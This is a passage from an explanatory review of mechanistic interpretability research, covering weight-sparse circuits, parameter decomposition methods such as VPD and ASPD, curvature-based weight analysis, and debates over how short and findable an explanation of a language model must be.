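The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. They only partly understood the third, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set.

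### Comparison with dense models

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted ordinary code about equally well, pruning both for each task. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average, whatever task loss they aimed for. Deleting a circuit from the sparse model while leaving the rest intact severely reduced performance on the task. By these tests, the circuits are both necessary and sufficient.

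Part of the 16-fold difference may come from measuring a circuit's size by its connections, meaning the nonzero weights between the units it keeps. If ten units feed ten others, a dense model has up to 100 connections between them, while a sparse model may have only a handful. But the sparse circuit still has to do the task with those few connections, so an analyst does have less to explain.

The tests of the circuits could be stricter. A unit fixed at its average sends the rest of the model the same signal whatever the text. Causal scrubbing, a more demanding test, replaces each supposedly irrelevant unit's activation with its value on some other text. Gao and colleagues report that this test was much harder to satisfy and that their circuits don't fully pass it.

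Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed gives smaller circuits and better predictions, because there are more places to put the same number of connections. As with pruned models, the file also has to record which weights are nonzero. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, this takes about 11.4 bits per nonzero weight, on top of the bits for its value.

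More training data also generally improved a sparse model's predictions but made its circuits larger. Gao and colleagues don't explain why. The result resembles the finding that longer training makes ordinary models less tolerant of rounding, but the two may have different causes.

### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. On NVIDIA's H100, these circuits can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The zeros in Gao and colleagues' models are scattered because training puts the connections wherever they are most useful, not in a regular pattern such as 2:4.

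Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The circuits for more complex tasks were already less tidy, with some concepts spread over several units that also had other functions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise lists unstable training and poor scalability as the main limitations of weight-sparse training. Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, released in 2020, but think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

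### Bridges to a dense model

A sparse model could still help explain a dense one if the two worked in similar ways. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models have trouble predicting the same tokens, and that their losses are about as strongly correlated as those of two dense models trained from different random starting values. But models can fail on the same tokens for different reasons, so the researchers also tried to connect the two kinds of model directly.

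They trained a sparse model alongside a small four-layer dense model whose weights they left unchanged. They added a bridge before every attention layer and MLP. Each bridge is a pair of simple networks that translate the dense model's activations into sparse ones and back. Training rewarded accurate translation and also rewarded combinations of the two models, such as dense early layers followed by sparse later ones, for producing the same predictions as the dense model alone.

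The sparse model learnt a circuit for closing quotation marks similar to the one described above. Gao and colleagues gave the dense model text that opened with a double quotation mark. They took the change that would make the sparse model's classifier respond as if the mark were single, used the bridge to translate it into a change in the dense model's activations, and added that. The dense model became much more likely to close with a single mark. A similar change to a unit that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon also worked, but had a weaker effect.

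Of Gao and colleagues' experiments, only these two explain anything inside an unchanged dense model. They show that the dense model represents the kind of quotation mark along a direction that the bridge can find, and that changing this direction changes the output. They don't show that the dense model locates the opening mark the same way the sparse one does. Testing that would require translating the other steps of the circuit and checking each one.

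The dense model was also tiny, and training a sparse counterpart with all the abilities of a large released model would be far too expensive. Gao and colleagues propose limiting the sparse model to one important kind of behaviour, such as refusal or deception. An analyst might then get a readable account of that behaviour, but would have to check it on text unlike the examples used to train the bridges.

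## What structure has been found by taking the weights apart?

Researchers have divided the weight matrices of a small language model into about 10,000 simple parts, and the model needs only about 200 of them at each position in a text. Many have recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to an open bracket. Unlike researchers who train sparse models, they left the weights unchanged, so their findings apply to the original model. But the account is incomplete. Researchers who studied a released model with 8 billion weights took apart only one of its matrices.

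### Reading singular vectors

In *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable* (2022), Beren Millidge and Sid Black tried to interpret weights without running the model. They used singular value decomposition to find directions in a weight matrix, then listed the tokens whose directions in the vocabulary were closest to each one. If the closest tokens were "March", "April" and "June", an analyst might guess that the direction has to do with months. Millidge and Black reported that many of the lists from GPT-2 models had a clear theme.

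Such a list shows which tokens a direction resembles, but not when the model uses that direction. Singular vectors must also be at right angles to each other, and a model may not arrange its computations that way. Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents three features along directions 120° apart. A matrix that reads this layer has at most two singular directions, so they can't match all three features. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, list this approach among those with limited interpretability.

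### From toy networks to a language model

Parameter decomposition tries to split a model's weights into parts according to how the model uses them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced an early version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and write it as a sum of lists of the same length, called components.

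The method trains the components towards three aims derived from the minimum description length principle. The components should add up to the original weights, because otherwise they might describe a different network with the same outputs. Only a few of them should be necessary on any one input. Each should also act along few directions in few layers, since a single component containing the whole network would otherwise meet the first two aims.

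For each input, Braun and colleagues use gradients to estimate how much each component of the weights affects the output. They run the network with only the highest-ranked components and train these to reproduce the original output. They tested this on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. In a network that passed many features through a narrow layer, they found one component per feature. In the other two, which computed more functions than they had neurons, they found one component per function, even when a function was spread over several layers.

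The method requires a lot of computing resources because each component is as long as the whole list of weights. For the small language model described below, 10,000 components would contain 283 billion numbers in total.

Stochastic parameter decomposition, which members of the same team published later in 2025, uses much smaller parts and tests them by removing some at random. The team applied it mainly to toy networks, and other researchers tried it on one layer of GPT-2 small. Random removals were too weak a test for language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that deliberately chosen removals could make the output worse than random. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore includes removals chosen to do harm in its training.

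### Subcomponents and masks

VPD divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. Each subcomponent consists of two vectors, v and u. It takes the dot product of the input with v and multiplies u by the result. For example, if v is (1, 0) and u is (0, 2), the input (3, 5) gives the output (0, 6).

A 768 × 768 matrix holds 589,824 weights, but each of its subcomponents can be described by only 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers. Unlike the terms of a singular value decomposition, subcomponents don't have to be at right angles to each other, and a matrix can have more of them than it has rows or columns. Each feature in superposition can therefore have its own subcomponent. A leftover matrix holds any difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents, and training keeps it small.

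A separate network receives the model's activations and assigns each subcomponent a causal importance, g, between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. To test these values, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each subcomponent by a mask:

mask = g + (1 − g) × r

Here r can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anything in between, and the model's output should hardly change. The leftover matrix always has an importance of 0.

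The training loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random masks | Changes in the model's output when every r is random |
| Adversarial masks | Changes in the output when an optimiser chooses every r to do as much damage as it can |
| Importance | High importance values, or many of them |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are important at a large number of positions |
| Leftover | A large leftover matrix |

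The frequency term discourages subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. If a subcomponent is fully important at s positions, the term adds s × log₂(1 + s) before scaling, which is about 9,970 for 1,000 positions. If training splits that subcomponent into two that are each fully important at 500 positions, the total falls to about 8,970.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by the precision each subcomponent needs. Rounding a subcomponent's numbers does damage wherever the model uses it, so a frequently used one needs more precise numbers. If the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, a subcomponent used four times as often needs one more bit per number to keep the total damage the same.

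### Why every combination must be removable

A weaker rule, requiring only that the model still works when all the unneeded parts are off at once, would allow a decomposition that is just a lookup table and explains nothing about how the model works. The decomposition could have a separate part for each training text, fitted to reproduce the model's output on that text and marked as unneeded on all others. An extra part, never marked as needed, could make the parts sum to the original weights.

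VPD rules this out by requiring the model to work with any combination of the unneeded parts on or off. Parts invented for other texts would fail this requirement, because switching them on would ruin the output. The rule also lets an analyst combine explanations, since the parts that explain one text and the parts that explain another should together still give the right output on both.

In the earlier example of back-up parts, output = min(1, a + b) and a = b = 1, so removing either part alone changed nothing. The table shows what VPD's rule allows in this case.

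| Importance of a | Importance of b | Lowest output under the permitted masks | Does this satisfy the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes, but with a higher penalty |

At least one of the parts must therefore count as needed. Bushnaq and colleagues penalise importance by raising each value to a power, which they lower from 2 to 0.4 during training. At 0.4, the penalty is 1 for marking one part as fully needed and 1.52 (2 × 0.5^0.4) for marking both as half needed, so the finished decomposition would probably list only one of them. An analyst would learn that the model needs a, but not that b could replace it, and would still have to test the parts together to find the back-up.

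The opposite problem arises when two parts cancel, for example if part a adds 1 to the output and part b subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, so the weaker rule would mark both as unneeded. VPD's rule marks both as needed, because removing either one alone changes the output. This difference could matter in models whose layers partly reverse what the previous layer added.

Thousands of parts have too many combinations to test them all, so training uses only some random masks and some harmful ones. How well the rule holds therefore has to be measured.

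### Results for a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and applied VPD to its 24 attention and MLP matrices, leaving out the embedding matrix. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed, 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The model needed an average of 205 subcomponents at each position, or 2.1% of the live ones.

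They then measured how well the model predicted new text with different subcomponents switched on and the leftover matrix removed. The last column compares each version with the original model at earlier points in its training. For example, 12% means the version predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training.

| Version | Loss | Training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
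| All 38,912 subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The loss of 2.72 shows that the subcomponents add up to almost exactly the original weights, but not that the live ones could reproduce the model's behaviour alone, since the other 28,940 were also on. The loss of 2.94 is a better test of the claim that about 205 subcomponents produce the model's output at each position. It corresponds to a 26% rise in perplexity, so these subcomponents account for much of the model's behaviour but miss much of what it learnt late in training.

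The decomposition did much worse against masks chosen to do harm, which shows that some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents strongly affect the output. An optimiser adjusted the strengths of these subcomponents step by step to change the output as much as possible. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. If these figures are in nats, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8.

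Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't survive every such attack. In a model that uses superposition, unused parts each add a little interference, which mostly cancels out. Suppose 10,000 unused parts each add or subtract 0.01 at random. Their total is typically about 1, but an adversary who removes all the negative ones gets a total of about 50. To make it harder to exploit the noise in a single text, they had the adversary use the same masks for 128 texts, so that it would find general flaws instead. They don't know how much robustness an explanation needs, but they expect that a better decomposition could be much more robust than this one.

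One result suggests that the parts VPD finds reflect structure in the model. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents as before, and the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, researchers who decompose activations often find that a larger dictionary splits broad features into narrower ones, so the number of features depends on the dictionary's size.

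They also compared VPD with transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP using a few active features at a time. With the same number of active parts, VPD predicted text better, but this advantage disappeared when they trained both methods on comparable objectives.

### What the parts do

Bushnaq and colleagues work out what a subcomponent does by looking at the text on which it is important. In the second attention layer, one key subcomponent responds to "it" and another to words such as "there" and "here". Both interact with a query subcomponent that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", so the model can recognise phrases such as "it is" and "there are". This mechanism is crude, since the verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

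Not every subcomponent has a single clear role. One responds to both female names and various scientific texts. Bushnaq and colleagues had the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro write short labels for the 10,000 most active subcomponents, and noticed that some labels missed part of what the subcomponent did.

Several attention heads in the second layer attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced most of this attention to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both spread across the heads. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. But the heads mostly read different information from those tokens and wrote it along different directions, so comparing only where they attend would overestimate their redundancy.

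Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model completes "The princess lost" with "her", to which it gives a probability of 0.586. A circuit of six subcomponents appears to work as follows:

1. At "princess", two subcomponents in the first MLP respond to the word and mark it as female.
2. Two subcomponents in the last attention layer carry this information to "lost", as part of the model's general habit of attending to the previous token.
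3. At "lost", two subcomponents in the third MLP respond to the verb and make a pronoun such as "her" more likely.

Ablating one of these subcomponents, in the last attention layer's output matrix, changed the full model's top prediction to "his". But the six are far from a full explanation. The table compares them with a larger circuit of 150 subcomponents, which Bushnaq and colleagues found by requiring the answer to stay the same under harmful masks as well.

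| All other subcomponents | Probability of "her" with 6 subcomponents | Probability of "her" with 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| At random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| At strengths chosen to do damage | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small circuit is more confident than the full model, which is a warning sign. It leaves out the parts that favour other words and the parts that suppress them. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects many earlier studies that found circuits by switching parts off. They didn't try to explain the whole 150-part circuit. For "The prince lost", they found a circuit of 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear in the 150-part circuit at the same positions.

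An analyst who understands a part should be able to change what it does. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its output direction with the direction for the letter "o", which made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit required no training examples.

A standard fine-tuning method, given 947 examples, did the same job with fewer side effects than the manual edit. With only ten examples, it had fewer side effects on the text around the emoticons but more on unrelated text. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their example as cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents.

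### What did the decomposition compress?

VPD greatly reduces how much of the model an analyst has to look at for any one prediction, but it may not reduce the size of the model as a whole. Bushnaq and colleagues don't give the totals below, which follow from the matrix shapes and subcomponent counts they report.

Each of the four layers has four 768 × 768 attention matrices and two 768 × 3,072 MLP matrices, so the 24 matrices hold 28.3 million weights. Describing an attention subcomponent takes 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers, and describing an MLP subcomponent takes 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. The 9,972 live subcomponents therefore take between 15.3 million numbers, if all are in attention matrices, and 38.3 million, if all are in MLP matrices. The limits on how many subcomponents each matrix could have, and an exact count for the second attention layer, narrow the range to between 18.8 and 37.4 million.

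| What the numbers describe | Numbers needed | Share of the original weights |
|---|---|---|
| The 24 original matrices | 28.3 million | 100% |
| All live subcomponents | 18.8 to 37.4 million | 66 to 132% |
| Live subcomponents in the second layer | 2.4 million | 33% of that layer's 7.1 million |
| Subcomponents needed at one position | 0.3 to 0.8 million | 1 to 3% |

Storing the live subcomponents might take a third fewer numbers than the original matrices, or a third more. The large saving comes from using only a few subcomponents at a time. This doesn't make the others surplus, just as idle experts in a mixture-of-experts model aren't necessarily redundant. The model needs different subcomponents for other tokens, and deleting the 98% that it doesn't need for "her" would destroy most of its other abilities.

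The second layer may contain a real surplus, however. Its query matrix has only 15 live subcomponents, although a matrix of that size can have 768 independent directions. These subcomponents take 23,040 numbers, about 4% of the matrix's 589,824 weights. This saving depends on how much error is acceptable, since running the whole model on only the needed subcomponents raises its loss to 2.94. The layer is also unusual in having only 848 live subcomponents, compared with 3,709 in the first layer and 3,472 in the last.

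The totals also leave out the network that determines which subcomponents are needed. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, 19 times as many as in the matrices it helps to explain. An analyst can add up the subcomponents and run the model without this network, but needs it to identify the roughly 205 that matter at each position. Whether to count it depends on the kind of short description the analyst wants, which the next section discusses.

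VPD offers only modest support for the idea that redundancy in the weights helps an analyst, because the method relies on the model using different parts on different inputs. A model could do that even with no surplus weights.

### One matrix of an 8-billion-weight model

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai developed activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD) to take apart larger models. VPD learns mainly from changes in the model's final output, which give little information about a matrix many layers earlier. ASPD instead trains the parts of each matrix to reproduce that matrix's own output. It also pairs each part with one feature of a sparse autoencoder trained at the same time, and the part is on exactly when that feature is active.

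ASPD was compared with VPD and a version of a transcoder on one matrix from each of three released models. A language model judged how consistent each part was by trying to pick the odd one out of five passages. The part was active on four of them, and a different part was active on the fifth. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Model and matrix | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
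| GPT-2 small, MLP matrix in layer 0 | 68% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP matrix in layer 13 | 62% | 29% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output matrix in layer 17 | 57% | 60% | 22% |

In Qwen-3-8B, they also tried to change one feature at a time by subtracting from the matrix the parts that most affected that feature. With ASPD, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on the chosen feature as when they subtracted the same number of random parts, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

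Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves on single matrices, and to estimate importance they used a smaller network than the original researchers had. These settings may partly explain why VPD's score fell to chance on Gemma and almost to chance on Qwen. The transcoder's success on Qwen suggests that learning from the matrix's own output matters more there than ASPD's particular design.

Cao and colleagues decomposed only one of the 252 matrices in Qwen-3-8B, which has 36 layers with seven matrices each. That matrix holds 16.8 million weights, about 0.2% of the model. The experiment shows that the method can produce consistent parts at this scale, but it can't show how such parts combine to produce an answer.

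The decomposition of that matrix is also much larger than the matrix. Cao and colleagues allowed 36,864 parts, each with 4,096 + 4,096 numbers, which makes 302 million numbers if all are in use, or 18 times the number of weights in the matrix. On average, only 32 parts are on for a token, and these contain about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the number in the matrix. As with VPD, any saving comes from using few parts at a time.

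ASPD is also less closely tied to the original weights. Its parts don't have to add up to the matrix, and the decomposition doesn't have to hold up under every combination of removed parts. The parts might therefore reproduce the matrix's output on ordinary text without matching how the matrix works. Cao and colleagues tried adding such requirements to their transcoder, but its scores generally fell.

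They decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, which let them look for connections between layers. They studied the Mary and John task described earlier. In a head that helps the model avoid repeating John's name, they found a query part and a key part that direct its attention. Subtracting both from the weights greatly weakened the head's usual attention pattern. They also found parts in earlier heads that detect repeated names and pass this information on.

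Other researchers had already worked out which heads perform this task, so Cao and colleagues knew where to look. The parts they found also show which weights within each head perform it, but the detail is uneven. In one head, they expected a part that responds to the word after "John", but found one that responds to the word after any name.

### Separating weights by curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) divides weights more coarsely, by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move along a direction. If a direction stores one memorised passage, moving the weights along it greatly increases the loss on that passage but hardly affects other text, so its average curvature is low. A direction that the model uses for many texts has a higher average curvature, even if it matters less to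 each of them.

Suppose changing one direction raises the loss by 2 on one text in 10,000, while changing another raises it by 0.1 on half of all texts. Averaged over all texts, the increases are 0.0002 and 0.05, so the second direction, which many texts share, looks 250 times as important.

Merullo and colleagues ranked directions in the weights of language and image models by average curvature and removed those with low curvature. The language models then recited much less memorised text. They also became worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, but largely kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant facts.

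The method therefore doesn't separate memorisation neatly from reasoning, since arithmetic got worse along with recitation, and it doesn't identify parts with specific roles. But it does show that average loss can be a misleading measure of redundancy. Directions that seem almost unnecessary on ordinary text can hold facts and skills that the model uses only occasionally, and an analyst who discarded them would leave those abilities unexplained.

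## Must an explanation be much shorter than the model, and can it be found efficiently?

An explanation of a language model could be as large as the model, provided that people can consult one part at a time or a program can read it for them. Nobody has found a complete explanation of a released model, and no theorem guarantees that one exists or that an analyst could find it in a reasonable time.

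### The terabyte argument

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should expect mechanistic interpretability to fail. One of its main arguments compares sizes:

- The weights of an advanced model, which hold everything it can do, take up terabytes.
- A useful explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp, so perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
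- If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a far simpler and more efficient model would probably have been enough.
- An account that keeps only the main features loses the rare cases, which are often where the danger lies.

In support, the article quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in a 2018 interview that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in a picture, the problem would have been solved long ago.

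A one-terabyte model is a billion times the size of a one-kilobyte paragraph, and redundancy in the weights closes very little of that gap. The model has 500 billion weights at 16 bits each. If it could memorise 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, as small models did in the experiments on random data, it would hold 125 to 225 gigabytes when full, which is still more than 100 million paragraphs.

The article is right that no paragraph could replace a large model. A text that let anyone work out every output would be a compressed copy of the model, and a paragraph can't hold all the arbitrary facts a model has memorised. But a short description doesn't guarantee an efficient model. "Search every possible continuation and pick the move with the best guaranteed result" describes perfect chess in one line, yet no computer could carry it out. An analyst may want to explain only one behaviour, which can take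 much less space. The circuit for closing quotation marks in a sparse model had 12 units and nine connections.

The point about rare cases is harder to answer. Directions in the weights that hardly matter on average can hold facts and skills the model rarely uses, so a summary that drops them will be wrong when the model does use them. The article also cites a 2023 DeepMind study of the 70-billion-weight Chinchilla model, in which researchers took months to find a group of neurons that seemed to perform one task. Those neurons accounted for less of the model's behaviour when the format of the task changed slightly.

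An AI Frontiers article recommends studying models from the top down, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. In representation engineering, for example, researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. The article's "strong argument" for this approach is that models often keep their overall behaviour after losing whole layers, which suggests that single components matter less than how they are organised.

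Layer removal is weaker evidence than that. A model that lost eight MLPs kept nearly all of its multiple-choice score but could no longer solve simple arithmetic problems. Models may also survive such losses because back-up parts take over, which an analyst can discover only by studying the parts. A top-down account is also very short, so it should miss rare cases too. For example, in a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries, a direction for honesty is a list of 4,096 numbers. The article's answer is that engineers can set a safety objective and directly measure whether the model meets it, but measurements on ordinary samples also tend to miss rare failures.

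### Reading an explanation in parts

Programmers can work on software too large for anyone to remember because they can open one function at a time. Nina, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong in 2024, takes well-written code as the standard for interpretability. Code becomes readable when its author divides the work into reusable functions and names them sensibly. Text alone is not enough to make code readable. "Minified" JavaScript, in which a tool has shortened the names and removed the layout, is smaller than the original but much harder to follow.

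If an explanation consists of parts and a map that connects them, each part and the map must fit in a person's memory, but the whole explanation doesn't have to. Parameter decomposition is an attempt at such an explanation, since the small model it was applied to needed only about 2% of its parts at any position in a text.

Reading a model one part at a time works well for questions like why it gave a particular answer. It works much less well for showing that a model never does something, because the exception could be in any part. If a model had 10 million parts and a person needed ten minutes for each, checking them all would take about 830 years of full-time work, so programs would have to do most of the reading.

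The explanations of the parts also have to fit together. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to merge explanations of single texts into explanations of whole kinds of text, and eventually of the entire model. They don't know how robust a decomposition must be for this, so they suggest that it should hold under the changes analysts would make in practice, on the inputs they care about.

Their circuit diagrams also leave out the function that turns one part's value into another's. A diagram shows how strongly the first part influences the second, but nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagram alone.

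### Which description should be short?

To apply the minimum description length principle, analysts have to decide what the description should cover.

| What the description covers | How a method describes it | What may still need a long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on one input | A sparse autoencoder lists the active features and their strengths | How the weights produce those features |
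| Weights needed on one input | VPD lists the needed subcomponents and the numbers in them | What the neurons do with the results |
| The whole computation on one input | No general measure exists yet | – |

Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the whole computation. They acknowledge that VPD minimises only a proxy for this, the length of the description of the weights involved.

Suppose VPD uses 3,840 numbers to describe each of two subcomponents that feed an MLP with 3,072 ReLU neurons. One sends its signal to a single neuron, so the MLP's response to that signal is a line with one bend. The other sends its signal to all 3,072 neurons, each of which may switch on at a different signal strength, so the response could have up to 3,072 bends. The second computation could be far more complicated, although both descriptions are the same length. Bushnaq and colleagues found early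 evidence that real subcomponents interact more simply than this worst case, but they call it far from definitive.

A description can also be short and still hard for people to understand. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, therefore add a second cost:

total = bits to describe the parts and their connections + bits to relate the parts to human concepts

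If a new decomposition describes the parts in 40 fewer bits but needs 50 more to relate them to familiar concepts, the explanation is 10 bits longer. Similarly, splitting a part makes each piece simpler but adds connections between the pieces.

Gauderis and colleagues have the analyst first choose how much error to allow in each part, then look for the shortest explanation within that limit. Because the limit applies to every part, an explanation must do more than predict the model's final output.

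### Are a model's concepts within human reach?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that trained networks already contain explanations that researchers can extract. A network can do well on new data only if it has learned regularities in the training data, and its internal steps show how it uses them. A faithful explanation has to match those steps as well as the outputs. The formula 100 × 101 / 2 therefore does not faithfully explain a program that adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, even though both give 5050.

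Even if an explanation can be extracted, people might not be able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that they could "explanatory optimism". The strong form is that people could understand everything important about how a model behaves, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form is that they could understand most of the important behaviour under the same conditions. This hope would fail if models relied heavily on "alien concepts", which people could not understand however they were translated.

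They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak form is true, but they offer no arguments that it is. Even if it is true, it may not answer the worry about rare cases. One suggested measure of "most" is the share of variation in behaviour that people can explain, and something a model does on one text in 10,000 would barely affect that share.

Gauderis and colleagues make this hope testable on a particular model. They give shorter codes to structures they expect people to understand more easily, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If they have ranked the structures correctly, a shorter description of a model is also easier to understand. If a model has no shorter description in this code, optimism fails for that model.

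Searching for a shorter description gives much stronger evidence when it succeeds, because the analyst can then examine the description. If the search finds nothing, the analyst can't tell whether no shorter description exists or the search was poor.

Gauderis and colleagues also cite a theorem that any efficiently computable function splits into pieces that each depend on only a few variables, with the number of pieces growing at most polynomially with the size of the input. But if that number grew with the cube of the input's size, an input of 1,000 numbers could need a billion pieces.

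### Shorter proofs and best guesses

Understanding a network can shorten a proof about it, at least when the network is small. In the 2024 study *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others trained a small transformer to pick the largest number in a list, then proved lower bounds on its accuracy in several ways. The Alignment Research Center discusses the study in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

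The longest proof checked every possible input and gave the exact accuracy, while the shortest established only that accuracy is at least 0%. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure guaranteed a higher accuracy for the same length, or the same accuracy in fewer steps.

Suppose the lists contain four numbers from 0 to 63. Checking every list takes 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) runs of the model. Suppose an analyst then discovers that the model gives larger numbers higher scores and copies the number with the highest score. The analyst would only need to check that the 64 scores are in the right order and that the model copies each of the 64 numbers correctly.

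A real attention head also draws slightly on the other numbers, and a proof has to assume that these small contributions combine in the worst possible way. A large network would have far too many of these contributions, so the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, thinks proofs about large networks are unworkable. It proposes "heuristic explanations", which assume that effects are unrelated unless someone points out a connection. We can use the same assumption to guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody has proved it. For the transformer that picks the largest number, such an estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

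The centre compares heuristic explanations by adding each explanation's length in bits to the bits of surprise that remain after it. Its example is a logic circuit that has eight yes/no inputs and always outputs TRUE. The inputs have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, so without an explanation, getting TRUE every time is as surprising as 256 coin tosses that all come up heads.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
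|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND gate in one half also corresponds to an OR gate in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, and noticing this reduces the surprise to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415, bits per input. Noticing all the patterns reveals that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other. The output is therefore "A or not A", which is always true, so no surprise remains.

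The pattern of NOT gates is essential to the full explanation, but noticing it improved the total by only 0.08 bits. An automatic search that kept only large improvements would have discarded it and stopped at 107 bits. This is one way a short explanation can exist but be hard to find.

The method also handles memorised facts sensibly. If a network has memorised random birthdays, a table of them is a good explanation unless a shorter one exists.

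### An explanation for a program to read

The terabyte argument is much weaker if people don't need to understand the explanation. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation can be about as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm uses the explanation to estimate how often the network will do something, such as produce a catastrophic output.

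The obvious alternative is to run the network on random inputs and count how often an event occurs, but this is impractical for very rare events. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Without knowing that the conditions are independent, we would need about 10¹⁸ samples.

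The centre conjectures that a suitable explanation always lets an algorithm do at least as well as sampling, which it calls the matching sampling principle. An estimate from n random inputs has an average squared error of

variance of the output / n

The algorithm gets about as much computing time as n runs of the network, and its error must be no larger than this. It must also deduce its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that the inputs it has tried are typical.

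An explanation could contain just the answer to the question it is tested on. To prevent this, the centre requires an explanation to give good estimates, on average, for many randomly chosen questions about the network. For a chat model, each question might be how often a conversation ends badly after a particular opening.

Suppose a logic circuit has 100 input bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a rough calculation suggests 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. An explanation might be that only the first ten bits affect the output. An algorithm given this explanation could test all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer. The explanation doesn't need to include a reason why 49% of the combinations give 1, because that may be pure chance.

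In 2025 the centre reported that it had an algorithm that matches sampling on one geometric problem with random data, and that it believed it had another for very wide MLPs with random weights. The second algorithm estimates the averages and correlations of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. The centre had also partly solved the case of a two-layer network with only the second layer trained. All three cases are far simpler than a trained transformer.

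Independent random weights, stored efficiently, have no patterns for a compressor to use. Yet the algorithm for random MLPs can estimate a network's average output without a separate explanation, by reading the weights and treating them as random. Incompressible weights may therefore need no explanation when the question is about average behaviour.

### Does every striking pattern have a reason?

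The hope for such explanations rests on the idea that a very unlikely pattern in a network must have a cause in its structure. In 2023, researchers at the centre stated a precise version of this idea, the computational no-coincidence conjecture, for reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs.

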